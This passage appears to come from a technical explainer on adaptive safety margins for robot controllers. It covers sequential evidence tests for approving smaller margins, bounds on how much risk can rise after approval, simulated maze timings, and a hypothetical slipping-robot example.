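where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, each shortfall within the margin multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each larger one multiplies it by 0.55. If $\delta=0.05$, the margin needs evidence of 20 for approval, which takes 62 steps in a row without a shortfall that exceeds it.

Approval shows only that the risk was below $\alpha$ at some time during the test. Before using the margin, the controller adds a bound on how much the risk could have risen since then. This bound depends on how far the state and commands have changed and how fast the disturbances can change. If the total is too high, the robot returns to the largest margin. New tests start at regular intervals so that approvals don't all go out of date.

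In a simulated maze, a robot that always used the largest margin took 54.4 seconds on average to reach its goal. With the best version of the adaptive method it took 51.3 seconds, so permanent caution added about three seconds, or 6 percent. With no margin it took 48.7 seconds. In 200 runs, the adaptive method never exceeded its risk limit at any step, but the limit was loose, allowing up to a 30 percent chance at each step that the shortfall would exceed the margin. The barrier condition failed on 7.4 percent of steps under the adaptive method and on none under permanent caution, although a failure doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

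The savings also depended on detailed knowledge of the obstacles and of how the disturbances could change. A version with cruder bounds on the increase in risk kept 97 percent of the largest margin on average and saved no time. The safety guarantee requires the largest margin to be safe and the bound on the increase in risk to be correct. If either assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, as with a pessimistic policy whose uncertainty set is wrong.

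Starting from the fallback works for the slipping robot only if the fallback provides evidence about the floor. On the carpet, the robot would never slip, so it would not learn whether the floor was dry. It could instead start each day on the floor, far from the stairs, and approach them only after its steps had ruled out a slip chance of 0.20 or more. On a dry floor with a slip chance of 0.05, this would take at least 49 steps on average if the chance of wrongly approving the floor were limited to 1 percent. If a pipe burst afterwards, the approval would be out of date, and the robot would again have to detect the wet floor in the distance left before the stairs.
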